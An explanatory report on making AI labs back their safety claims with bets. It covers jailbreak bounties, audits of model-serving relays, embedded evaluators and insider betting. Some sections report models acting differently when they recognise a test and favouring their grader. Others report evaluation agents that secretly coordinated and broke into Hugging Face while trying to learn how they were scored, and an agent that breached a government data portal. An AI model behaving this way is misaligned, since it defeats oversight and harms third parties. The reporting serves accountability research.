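A flat statement that the lab paused every such workload implies p = 0, so the bet again pays 100 to 1. At those odds, someone with good reason to doubt the statement would find the bet attractive even with only a partial audit. If five of 10,000 workloads broke the rule, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them 41% of the time, and a $100 bet would earn about $4,000 on average. But the bettor depends on OpenAI to give the auditor complete logs.

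A promise to publish something is easier to check. Anthropic commits to regularly evaluating its models against catastrophic-risk thresholds and publishing the findings, and anyone can see whether a report appears. Someone who bet against the company would win if it missed a publication date, but the missed date would be little evidence of whether the model was safe.

### Whether catastrophe is unlikely

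Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". The Anthropic risk report from August includes a claim that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely", and supports it with four narrower claims that use "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A contract would have to turn such words into numbers, and the payout depends heavily on which numbers. With a house edge of 0.001, a $100 bet could win about $50,000 if "low" meant 0.1% a year, but only about $1,900 if it meant 5%. The event needs a definition too:

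> Mythos 5.1, acting against Anthropic's intentions, causes at least 1,000 deaths by 1 September 2027. An official inquiry decides whether the model caused them.

Some bettors, and probably the escrow used to pay them, would survive a disaster on that scale but not human extinction.

In 2024, Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn found a partial way round this problem. Colbourn thought AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, while Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo paid first, giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

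If the optimist pays first, the pessimist gets the money while he can still use it, but the optimist has to trust him to repay. Grilo assumed that he could otherwise have earned 5% a year in shares after inflation, so he needed to get back at least 60% of what Colbourn would owe. He was relying only on informal signatures and what he knew of Colbourn. Colbourn was willing to bet as much as $250,000 with others, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract backed by his house. Escrow would defeat the purpose, because if Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he could just as well give €10,000 of his own money to PauseAI without betting.

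Readers also can't infer much from the terms about how likely either man thought extinction was. Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%, which makes the bet roughly break even before inflation. But he also thought PauseAI could do far more with money in 2024 than in 2027, and he wanted to show publicly that he was serious. Critics told him an ordinary loan would have been cheaper.

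A forced version would put the lab in Grilo's place. If the lab claimed a 1% risk of extinction over the next year, it would have to give $100 to any outsider who asked. If people were still alive a year later, the outsider would owe the lab about $101 plus ordinary interest. Ignoring interest, someone who thought the risk was 10% would expect to gain about $9. But the offer would also attract people no bank would lend to, and some who never meant to repay. A 1% premium wouldn't cover many defaults. The lab would in effect have to lend to strangers, which seems to rule out a forced bet on extinction.

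Outsiders could bet on warning signs instead. Anthropic settled on a risk rating of "low" partly because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and it reassesses the risk when it releases a new model. In September, an outsider could have bet that the next card would rate the risk above "low". She would have lost in November, when the rating for Mythos 5.2 stayed at "low", as Mowshowitz reports. As with a bet on whether OpenAI will reclassify Sol, the lab itself decides the outcome.

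### The prizes labs already offer

Labs already pay some outsiders to test whether safeguards resist attack. OpenAI's biology bounty rewards a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer a whole set of test questions about biological risks. OpenAI ran a round for ChatGPT agent in 2025 and two later rounds, described in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, it turned the bounty into a continuing private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

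| Model | What one prompt had to do | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | Answer ten questions | $25,000 for the first success; $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Answer ten questions without triggering moderation | The same, with smaller awards possible |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop (April 2026) | Answer five questions without triggering moderation | $25,000 for the first success, with smaller awards possible |
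| GPT-5.6 (from July 2026) | Defeat OpenAI's predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000, with smaller awards possible |

Applicants to the July programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI decides at its discretion whether a partial success deserves a smaller award. Its announcement does not mention an outside judge or give the number of participants or the amount paid in earlier rounds. OpenAI raised the top prize for GPT-5.5 from $25,000 to $50,000 with less than three weeks of testing left, which could mean that the safeguards had become harder to break or that too few people were trying.

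Anyone could take a forced bet on the same challenge, but they would have to risk their own money. If OpenAI claimed a 10% chance that somebody would succeed within a year, the odds would be about 8 to 1 with an edge of 0.01, and a challenger would have to stake about $6,100 to win $50,000. If it claimed 1%, she would stake only about $1,000. OpenAI would offer better odds the more confident it said it was in its safeguards, whereas the bounty pays $50,000 whatever OpenAI claims.

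A skilled researcher with no savings is better off with the bounty, since she risks only her time. The bet suits someone who has good reason to think the safeguards are weak but couldn't break them herself, because she can bet that somebody else will succeed.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize may only show that the work wasn't worth the money. Suppose a researcher expects an attempt to take 200 hours and could earn $100 an hour elsewhere. The attempt costs her $20,000 in forgone earnings, so it pays only if her chance of winning the $50,000 is above 40%. If everyone in the programme has a one-in-three chance, nobody motivated by money will try, and the prize will go unclaimed even though the safeguards are quite weak. In the rounds that paid only the first success in full, the risk that a rival would finish first made an attempt even less attractive.

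Failed attempts to break a model's safeguards are stronger evidence that the safeguards work when more people have seriously tried. Suppose each attempt would have a 10% chance of breaking weak safeguards and no chance of breaking strong ones. If 20 people try independently and all fail, that result is about eight times as likely with strong safeguards as with weak ones. If only two people try and both fail, it is about 1.2 times as likely, which is very weak evidence. Outsiders can't tell which case they are looking at unless OpenAI publishes how many people tried and how hard.

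If the non-disclosure agreement covers results, a winner may have to keep quiet, and outsiders may not even know that OpenAI has paid the prize. An unclaimed prize for GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop is also weak evidence about the same model in another product, or about jailbreaks that work on only one or two questions.

A bounty could still help settle bets. OpenAI could publish the probability that someone will complete its challenge by a given date, let anyone bet against that figure, and announce the result. The prize would pay people to look for a jailbreak, and OpenAI would lose money on the bets, on average, if it set the probability too low. But OpenAI would choose who could enter the challenge, so it could improve its chance of winning the bets by admitting few people who were likely to succeed.

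## What can outsiders test, and what stays hidden?

An outsider with an ordinary account can check, without the lab's permission, whether a public service such as OpenAI's delivers the model and the amount of reasoning it sells. By late 2026, betting methods often needed fewer than a hundred requests to do this. Most safety claims are much harder to test because they concern models, settings and records that only the lab can see, or behaviour that may change when a model detects a test.

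### Checking what a service delivers

Many customers reach AI models through relays, companies that pass requests on to a lab's service. A relay can save money by secretly lowering the effort setting. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an audit called SWAP that detects this. The tester sends the relay the same puzzle twice, in random order, once at the effort she paid for and once at a lower one. The puzzle might be a position in Nim, a game of taking stones from heaps, and a program checks the answers. If the relay runs both requests at the lower effort, either answer is equally likely to be the better one.

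The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets each time that the paid answer will be better. She doesn't know what fraction to stake, so she spreads the dollar evenly over every fraction from none to all. Six wins in a row bring her to about $18, and seven to about $32. She certifies the relay once she has $20. Ville's inequality shows that this threshold limits a cheat's chance of passing to 5%.

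SWAP worked on 20 of the 27 models that Zhang and colleagues tried. A certificate took as few as 14 requests and cost between $0.001 and $3.70. They also built a relay to measure how often the audit was wrong. Every honest service passed, but so did 3.7% of those that lowered the effort. They ran 89 audits on seven commercial relays, and six of the relays failed at least one. Of the 20 failures, they classed nine as lowered effort and eleven as raised effort, which increases the bill for customers who pay by the token. At one relay, a low-effort request cost about five times as much as at another relay that handled it normally.

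A pass is more trustworthy than a failure, because the 5% limit covers only the risk of passing a cheat. Two of the relays that failed may be honest services that had an unlucky run. On an honest connection, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 95% of the puzzles at the paid effort and 67% at the low one. One relay scored 90% and 70% and was classed as lowering the effort, while the other scored 90% and 72% and was classed as raising it. A bettor could still treat a failed audit as a reason to bet, but the relay would have good grounds to dispute it as proof. A cheating relay might still pass by lowering the effort only slightly, or by recognising the puzzles and giving only them the full effort.

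Other audits check whether a service is running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. When asked for random digits or a random colour, each model tends to favour certain answers, which help identify it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses such requests in an audit called IRIS. When a service sent 30% of its requests to a different model, IRIS detected the switch 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. Those figures cover only pairs of models whose answers differed enough to tell them apart.

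IRIS fixes the number of requests in advance, while *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) lets the tester stop as soon as she has enough evidence. She sends the service a prompt, and her own copy of the advertised model answers the same prompt eight times. A program then gives each of the nine answers a probability of being the service's, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Her bet pays nine times the probability given to the service's real answer. If the service runs the advertised model, its answer is one more draw from that model, so this probability averages one ninth and she breaks even on average.

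Bortolato tested this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and three cheaper substitutes. Programs that learned the difference during the audit typically detected the substitution after 36 to 218 requests. A program trained beforehand on the expected substitute needed 23 to 50. But when the service cheated in an unexpected way, by making the real model's answers more predictable, that program never detected it, while the programs that learned during the audit always did. Choosing prompts based on which had worked so far reduced the number of requests by 8% to 61%. False alarms occurred in at most 5.3% of runs.

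A tester may also want to know what share of her requests went to the wrong model. In *SLICE* (2026), Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron mixed real answers from a larger and a smaller Qwen model, with the smaller one supplying 0%, 10% or 30%. Their method keeps a range of plausible shares and narrows it after each answer. Over 300 answers, it wrongly ruled out the true share in fewer than 10% of runs, as designed. A range calculated with IRIS's method, which assumes a fixed number of answers, ruled out the true share more often than that limit allows when the tester checked after every answer, much as repeated checks make a p-value unreliable.

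### Resellers are easier to audit than labs

These audits could expose a reseller, but they are much less useful against the lab that makes the model. Bortolato's tester needs her own copy of the model, and she cannot get one if the model is closed, as Claude is. IRIS needs a trusted connection to the real model, which for a closed model usually means the lab's own service.

A bettor could record a model's characteristic behavior, or fingerprint, on release day and compare it later. That might reveal a change after release, but it couldn't show whether the released model was the one the lab had tested for its system card. The comparison could also flag innocent differences. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because they ran it with different numerical precision or software. Other researchers have shown that a cheat can train a weaker model to imitate a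 stronger one's fingerprint.

SWAP compares a service only with itself, so a tester could use it on a lab's own service. But it couldn't audit seven models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which both reason for as long as a puzzle requires even at low effort. Zhang and colleagues found one kind of puzzle that separated Fable's two effort settings, but none that did so for Astra. Using that puzzle on Fable cost about $1.30 per pair of requests and more than $10 for a full audit.

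### What a public account doesn't reach

When a model refuses a request, an outsider learns little about what it could do without its safeguards. SecureBio could separate GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities from the effect of its safeguards because OpenAI supplied variants with some of the filters off. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only the two combined. She also sees little or none of the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which can reveal a plan that isn't visible in the answer.

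The most capable models may not be public at all. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR got access to the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such access matters because some of the worst failures could happen while a lab uses a model internally, long before release. It adds that the danger often depends as much on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, as on the model. Someone with only a public account cannot see those procedures. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

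Outsiders need training records to check claims about what a lab rewarded. If a lab says its training did not encourage deception, an outsider would need to see the training data and the scores the model received. Labs also keep some test questions secret, partly so that models cannot learn the answers. An outsider's own questions may not match the secret ones, as with OpenAI's injection attacks.

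Even assessors invited by a lab may not all test the same version of a model. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors of its model o3 both early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development) and the final launch candidates.

The service can change after release as well. Zhang and colleagues ran the same SWAP test of Gemini 3 Flash over an honest connection on four dates. On 24 October, the high setting beat the low one by 26 percentage points. On 26 November, the gap was only seven points, mainly because the low setting had improved. A bettor who measured correctly in October could therefore lose a bet settled in November.

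### Weak tests favour the lab

A claim that a model lacks a capability looks true whenever the tester fails to bring it out. In the SWAP results, Tencent's model Hy4 solved none of a set of Nim positions with reasoning off and all of them with reasoning on. Gemini 4 Argon solved every puzzle in its set at high effort over an honest connection, but only 1% through one of the commercial relays. Someone who knew the model only through that relay would have concluded that it couldn't do such puzzles.

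Suppose a lab claims that its model completes a dangerous task in at most 5% of attempts. A skilled team with good tools could get it to succeed 30% of the time, but an outsider's simpler set-up succeeds only 4% of the time. If she makes 20 attempts, there is a 44% chance that all of them fail. She would then have what looks like overwhelming evidence for the lab's claim, because 20 failures are about 450 times as likely at a success rate of 5% as at 30%. More attempts with the same set-up would make her even more confident in the wrong conclusion.

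Tests mostly err by understating what a model can do, since poor elicitation can hide an ability but can't create one. A lab's own staff can also miss an ability, and they have little reason to keep trying once a low score supports the claim they want to publish. Outsiders who could win money by finding the ability would try harder, but they would usually lack the lab's tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

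### When the model notices the test

Better access doesn't solve the problem if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly against instructions. In their tests, the training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. It also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and they found that this recognition reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model noticing the test.

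Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions a later joint study of versions of o3 from different stages of one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions favoured the grader's preferences more often. A model that favours its grader might do whatever a safety test appears to reward. Awareness of tests was also common in Mythos 5.2's audits, as the previous section described.

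Suppose a model gives a prohibited answer to 3% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but to only 0.5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of test requests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3%, or 1%. The lab publishes 1% in good faith. An outsider or a judge who repeats the test would also get about 1%. A bettor who suspected the real figure was 3% would lose money despite being right about ordinary use.

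The lab can also look at records of ordinary use. An outsider's smaller advantage is that she can hide her tests among real work, spread over accounts that look like any other customer's, and so may learn something that a formal evaluation misses.

### Permission to test

To check a claim about harmful requests, the researcher with 500 test requests has to behave much like the users labs ban. Terms of service commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, and she could lose her account before she had enough answers. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two kinds of "safe harbour" to people who test models in good faith. One is a promise not to sue them if they follow agreed rules for disclosing their findings. The other protects their accounts from suspension, with independent reviewers or an appeals process to decide who qualifies.

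Labs already accept part of this idea for ordinary software security. OpenAI welcomes good-faith hackers and pays rewards for bugs. But it asks people who report a vulnerability not to publicise the details while it works on a fix, and it directs AI safety problems to separate channels.

Similar rules for AI safety would be hard to combine with betting. If a bettor reported a jailbreak and OpenAI fixed it before the judge tried it, she could lose the bet, unless the contract covered the safeguards as they stood at release. Other bettors wouldn't learn about the jailbreak in the meantime. A company could also argue that someone who profits from a failure isn't testing in good faith. A forced-bet rule would need to state explicitly that testers keep their protection when they have money at stake.

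### How the truth came out in three cases

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the public version and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger set-up, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December. Epoch didn't need OpenAI's help to find the lower score because it had the questions and could use the model.

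No outsider could have tested the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and judged that the published case didn't adequately support the claim. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In March, METR reviewed a different Anthropic report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear. The contrast makes it seem less likely that METR prepared its verdict on the February report for Anthropic's benefit. Neither review showed that a disaster was likely. A bettor would have learned that the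 argument was weak, which could justify placing a bet but couldn't determine who had won it.

OpenAI itself disclosed the clearest failures of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Outsiders could see the damage at Hugging Face, but they needed OpenAI's internal records to trace how the agents had reasoned and cooperated. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

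Other incidents took longer to emerge. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and according to Information Age the government didn't hear of it until September. Suppose someone had bet in May that an OpenAI agent would breach a government system by the end of August. She would have been right, but a judge who ruled on 1 September using public information would have given the money to OpenAI.

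### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, who have company equipment and a workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

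METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which it said could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different view.

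By contrast, METR said that the redactions in its report on the exercise with four labs earlier in the year removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. Evaluators with closer access may learn more without being able to tell readers much more, because the most useful evidence is often what a lab most wants to keep from competitors.

A month after Anthropic, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask all four to redact confidential information and delay publication. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. The terms below come from the evaluators' announcements and OpenAI's, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail.

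| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether training, tests or internal use lead models to work covertly against OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would show it | Two reports; statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring systems | Its own assessments |
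| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Selected findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will see raw reasoning, internal test transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such a model. The full report will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.

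Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. He is also doubtful about Goodfire's role, which he thinks resembles contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

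### Could these evaluators bet, or help others to?

The evaluators who know the most about a lab's claims would be the wrong people to bet on them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. A bet against the company would create a similar conflict in the opposite direction, because the evaluator would profit from a bad finding. It would also give the lab a reason to dismiss that finding, and probably to restrict access. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which seem hard to reconcile with an open bet against OpenAI.

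Evaluators could still help other people bet. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying a lab's specific safety claims, which is close to what a bettor needs. However, OpenAI will receive Transluce's report before the public does. If the report contradicted a published figure, OpenAI could correct the figure before anyone could bet against it. The correction would give readers a more accurate figure but remove the chance to win a bet.

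Bettors might also learn something from what evaluators couldn't publish. Suppose OpenAI put the chance that a model had tried to work against the company during internal use at 10%, and a bettor thought it was 8%. She wouldn't bet. Apollo then reports that OpenAI has declined to confirm an employee's account of the matter. If she thinks OpenAI would decline 60% of the time after such an attempt and 20% of the time otherwise, her estimate rises to about 21%. With a house edge of 0.01, she would expect to profit from a bet if her estimate were above 10.9%, so the refusal alone would give her a reason to bet. But she could collect only if a judge learned what had happened, and the employee's account might be the best evidence of it.

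## What happens to the betting when insiders know more than the bettors?

Even if judges always learned the truth and settled every bet correctly, most bettors would know little about any particular lab, because so much of the evidence stays inside the company. They might only suspect in general that some labs understate their failure rates. Whether they bet would then depend on how common they think false claims are.

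### Betting on suspicion alone

This example uses invented figures and applies Kraft's formula to a case he didn't discuss. Every lab claims that its model gives a prohibited answer 1% of the time. The honest labs are right, but the dishonest labs' models actually give one 5% of the time. The house edge is 0.01, so a $1 bet on the next answer wins $49.50 if that answer is prohibited.

Against an honest lab, the bettor loses 49.5 cents on average (0.01 × 49.5 − 0.99). Against a dishonest one, she gains $1.525 (0.05 × 49.5 − 0.95). If a share f of the labs is dishonest and she can't tell which, her average gain per dollar is

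1.525f − 0.495(1 − f),

which is positive when f is above 0.495/2.02, or about 24.5%. Above that share she should bet against every lab, and below it against none.

With truthful settlement, a lab can therefore lose money on a false claim even when no bettor has any evidence about that lab. If 40% of the labs are dishonest, betting against all of them earns about 31 cents per dollar staked. If bettors stake the $20,200 per draw that $1 million in escrow covers at these odds, a dishonest lab loses about $30,800 per draw on average, while an honest one earns $10,000. But if only 10% are dishonest, the same strategy loses 29 cents per dollar, so nobody bets and the dishonest labs pay nothing.

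The table shows how common false claims have to be before betting against everyone pays.

| True rate at the dishonest labs | With ε = 0.01 | With ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 9.9% |
| 3% | 49% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 1.1% |

A narrower edge makes it much harder to lie unnoticed in a mostly honest industry. It also cuts an honest lab's average profit from 49.5 cents to 9 cents per dollar staked.

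Kraft analyses a single miner, reasoning that a crowd of honest and dishonest miners is equivalent to one miner who cheats some of the time. His guarantee therefore limits only the average. If labs are as calculating as his miners and the escrow is large enough, the share of claims that are false in the example should settle at around 24.5%, where bettors break even. The true rate of prohibited answers then averages 1.98% across all labs, which is exactly Kraft's limit. That may satisfy a player whose treasure chests depend on many different miners, but a customer who uses one dishonest lab's model still gets prohibited answers 5% of the time.

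Bettors can learn from a lab's record, which grows with each settled bet. By the 20-fold standard used earlier for imaginary bets, about 73 draws are enough to distinguish a true rate of 5% from a claimed 1%. Someone who staked $1 on each draw would lose about $36 on an honest lab, but could raise her stakes against any lab that looked dishonest. Occasional lying is therefore safest when a claim gets few draws, perhaps because grading is expensive or the lab soon replaces the model. It is also safe if nobody is willing to lose the first $36.

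### Why a willing opponent is bad news

In a voluntary market, a lab can refuse a bet, so a bettor should consider why it accepts. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that rational people with no other reason to trade will not bet with each other just because some of them have received private information. The theorem assumes that they dislike risk and agree on how to interpret evidence. If both sides bet only to profit from each other, the lab's willingness to bet suggests that it knows something the bettor doesn't.

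In their example, two people consider an even $1 bet, and their chances of winning depend on which of five signals has occurred. The first knows it is signal 3 or 4, and the second knows it is 2 or 3. On that information, each thinks he has a two-in-three chance of winning, so both would naively accept.

But the first person can work out what his opponent would do if the signal were 4. The opponent would know only that it was 4 or 5. He would also know that the first person refuses to bet at 5, so if the first person agreed to bet, the signal would have to be 4. The opponent loses three times out of four at 4, so he would refuse. If the opponent accepts, then, the signal must be 3, where the chances are even. The first person has no advantage there, so he declines if he dislikes risk even slightly.

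An AI lab usually knows far more about its model than the bettor does. Suppose again that 40% of labs are dishonest. In a voluntary market, only the honest labs would accept her bet, and she would lose 49.5 cents per dollar each time one did. Under the forced-bet rule, no lab can refuse, so she keeps her average gain of 31 cents.

The lab still decides what to publish. If it knows anyone can bet against its figure and publishes 1% anyway, that is some evidence that the figure is right. So a bettor would have to estimate the share of false claims among labs that already face the rule, which may be lower than the share today.

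### A dealer who cannot widen his margin

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, study a dealer who sets his prices and trades with anyone. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) describes a simple version in which a share turns out to be worth either $1 or nothing. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely, one customer in five knows which will happen, and the others buy or sell at random. The dealer breaks even if he sells at 60 cents and buys at 40, because he loses 40 cents to each informed customer and earns an average of 10 cents from each of the others. If two customers in five are informed, he has to sell at 70 cents and buy at 30 to break even. The paper adds that this simple link between the proportion of informed customers and the gap between the two prices needs modifying when the gap changes over time.

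With too many informed customers, the dealer may be unable to break even at any price, and trading stops. Glosten and Milgrom point out that stopping trade worsens the problem, because trades are how the insiders' information reaches everybody else. The market then stays closed until the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way. They suggest that everyone might benefit if the dealer had to accept losses on some trades and could recover the money on others, and they note that some exchanges impose similar restrictions.

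A forced bet fixes the margin and forbids the lab to stop trading, so even an honest lab can lose money to better-informed people. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 90% chance that its model's failure rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%, so its best estimate is 1.4%. If the only people who bet are those who know that the rate is 5%, the lab has to claim about 4.05% to avoid losing to them. It then overstates its failure rate for the same reason that a dealer would widen its margin. Kraft's rule discourages this by also allowing bets that a failure won't happen, which people who know that the true rate is 1% could win. A lab that is unsure of its own rate may therefore lose to informed bettors whatever it publishes.

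### Employees who bet

The best-informed potential bettors work for the lab. In December 2025, several accounts on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The Information reported that four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, and that betting on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. The winning bets raised suspicions of inside knowledge but didn't prove it.

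OpenAI later fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report, says that OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or the trades.

In the largest insider betting case involving a company that develops frontier AI, the bets were on Google's annual list of popular searches, not on AI safety. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering over the bets. They allege that he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million after looking at the data in an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Google put him on leave and said that the tool was available to all employees (CBS News, *Google employee accused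 of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*). In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

Outside evaluators could face the same temptation. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reports a case at one of the world's largest accounting firms.

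Betting on inside information may be common. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on a US strike on Iran in the hours before it happened. In two years of Polymarket data they found more than 210,000 suspicious bets, which won nearly 70% of the time and earned an estimated $143 million, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. A suspicious pattern doesn't prove that a particular bettor had inside information, and Mitts says the scope of the problem is open to debate.

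*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date. Many bets on safety claims would take that form, for example a bet that someone will break a model's safeguards by September.

Few companies had explicit rules on insiders' prediction-market bets in early 2026. Semafor contacted more than 100 organisations for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) and named OpenAI as one of the exceptions. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026), OpenAI forbids employees to use confidential information, whereas the gunmaker Smith & Wesson forbids any position in a prediction market connected to the company. Intelligize also notes that the controls Anthropic was considering on employees' share sales would not stop someone from betting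 on the date of a model release.

A rule like OpenAI's would be hard to enforce against bets on safety claims. An employee could say she had relied only on the published system card, and her employer would struggle to show that something she saw at work had influenced her. A ban on all bets against one's own employer is easier to enforce, but it would still let people at rival labs bet. They know how to test models and may be the most skilled bettors who owe no duty to the lab they bet against.

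### Should insiders be free to bet?

Insiders' bets can reveal what they know to everyone else. The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency* argues that markets could keep the public and policymakers informed about what happens inside AI labs, but warns that they might also leak dangerous information or make insiders even richer. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) argue against applying stock-market rules on insider trading to prediction markets. Edelstein (2026), in *Guidance For Use Of Prediction Markets*, sums up their advice as trading what you know and not what you control, and quotes them: "Lawfully informed traders should remain free to trade."

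Evidence that informed traders improve prices is mixed. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* cites a finding by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that 3.14% of Polymarket accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. But *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found larger forecasting errors in markets with more "toxic" order flow, a common sign of informed trading. It also found smaller errors in markets with wider margins, perhaps because these niche markets attract specialists. Neither pattern shows what would happen if more insiders traded in a given market.

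In a forced bet, the lab's claim fixes the odds, so there is no market price for insiders to move. Other people could learn from an insider's bet only if they could see how much money was bet against each lab. Suppose 10% of labs are dishonest, and large anonymous bets appear against half of the dishonest labs and 5% of the honest ones. A lab that attracts such a bet has about a 53% chance of being dishonest, far above the 24.5% chance that others need before they join in. If the stakes are secret, the insider collects her winnings and other people learn almost nothing until the lab's losses become public.

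An insider's bet may drive other bettors away, because the escrow covers only a limited amount of betting. If insiders take half of the betting available against dishonest labs, a larger share of the bets left for uninformed bettors is against honest labs. Betting against every lab is then profitable only if more than about 39% of labs are dishonest, up from 24.5%.

The legal objection is that the information belongs to the employer. *Do Your Insider Trading Policies Cover the Prediction Markets*, by the law firm Proskauer, explains that employees have a duty not to use confidential information for personal benefit without telling their employer. Calling the bet an event contract should not change that. An insider's winnings on Polymarket come from other traders, but under a forced bet they would come from her own employer, which makes the breach more direct. Still, an employer that published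 a false figure deserves less sympathy than a stranger who didn't know he was betting against an insider.

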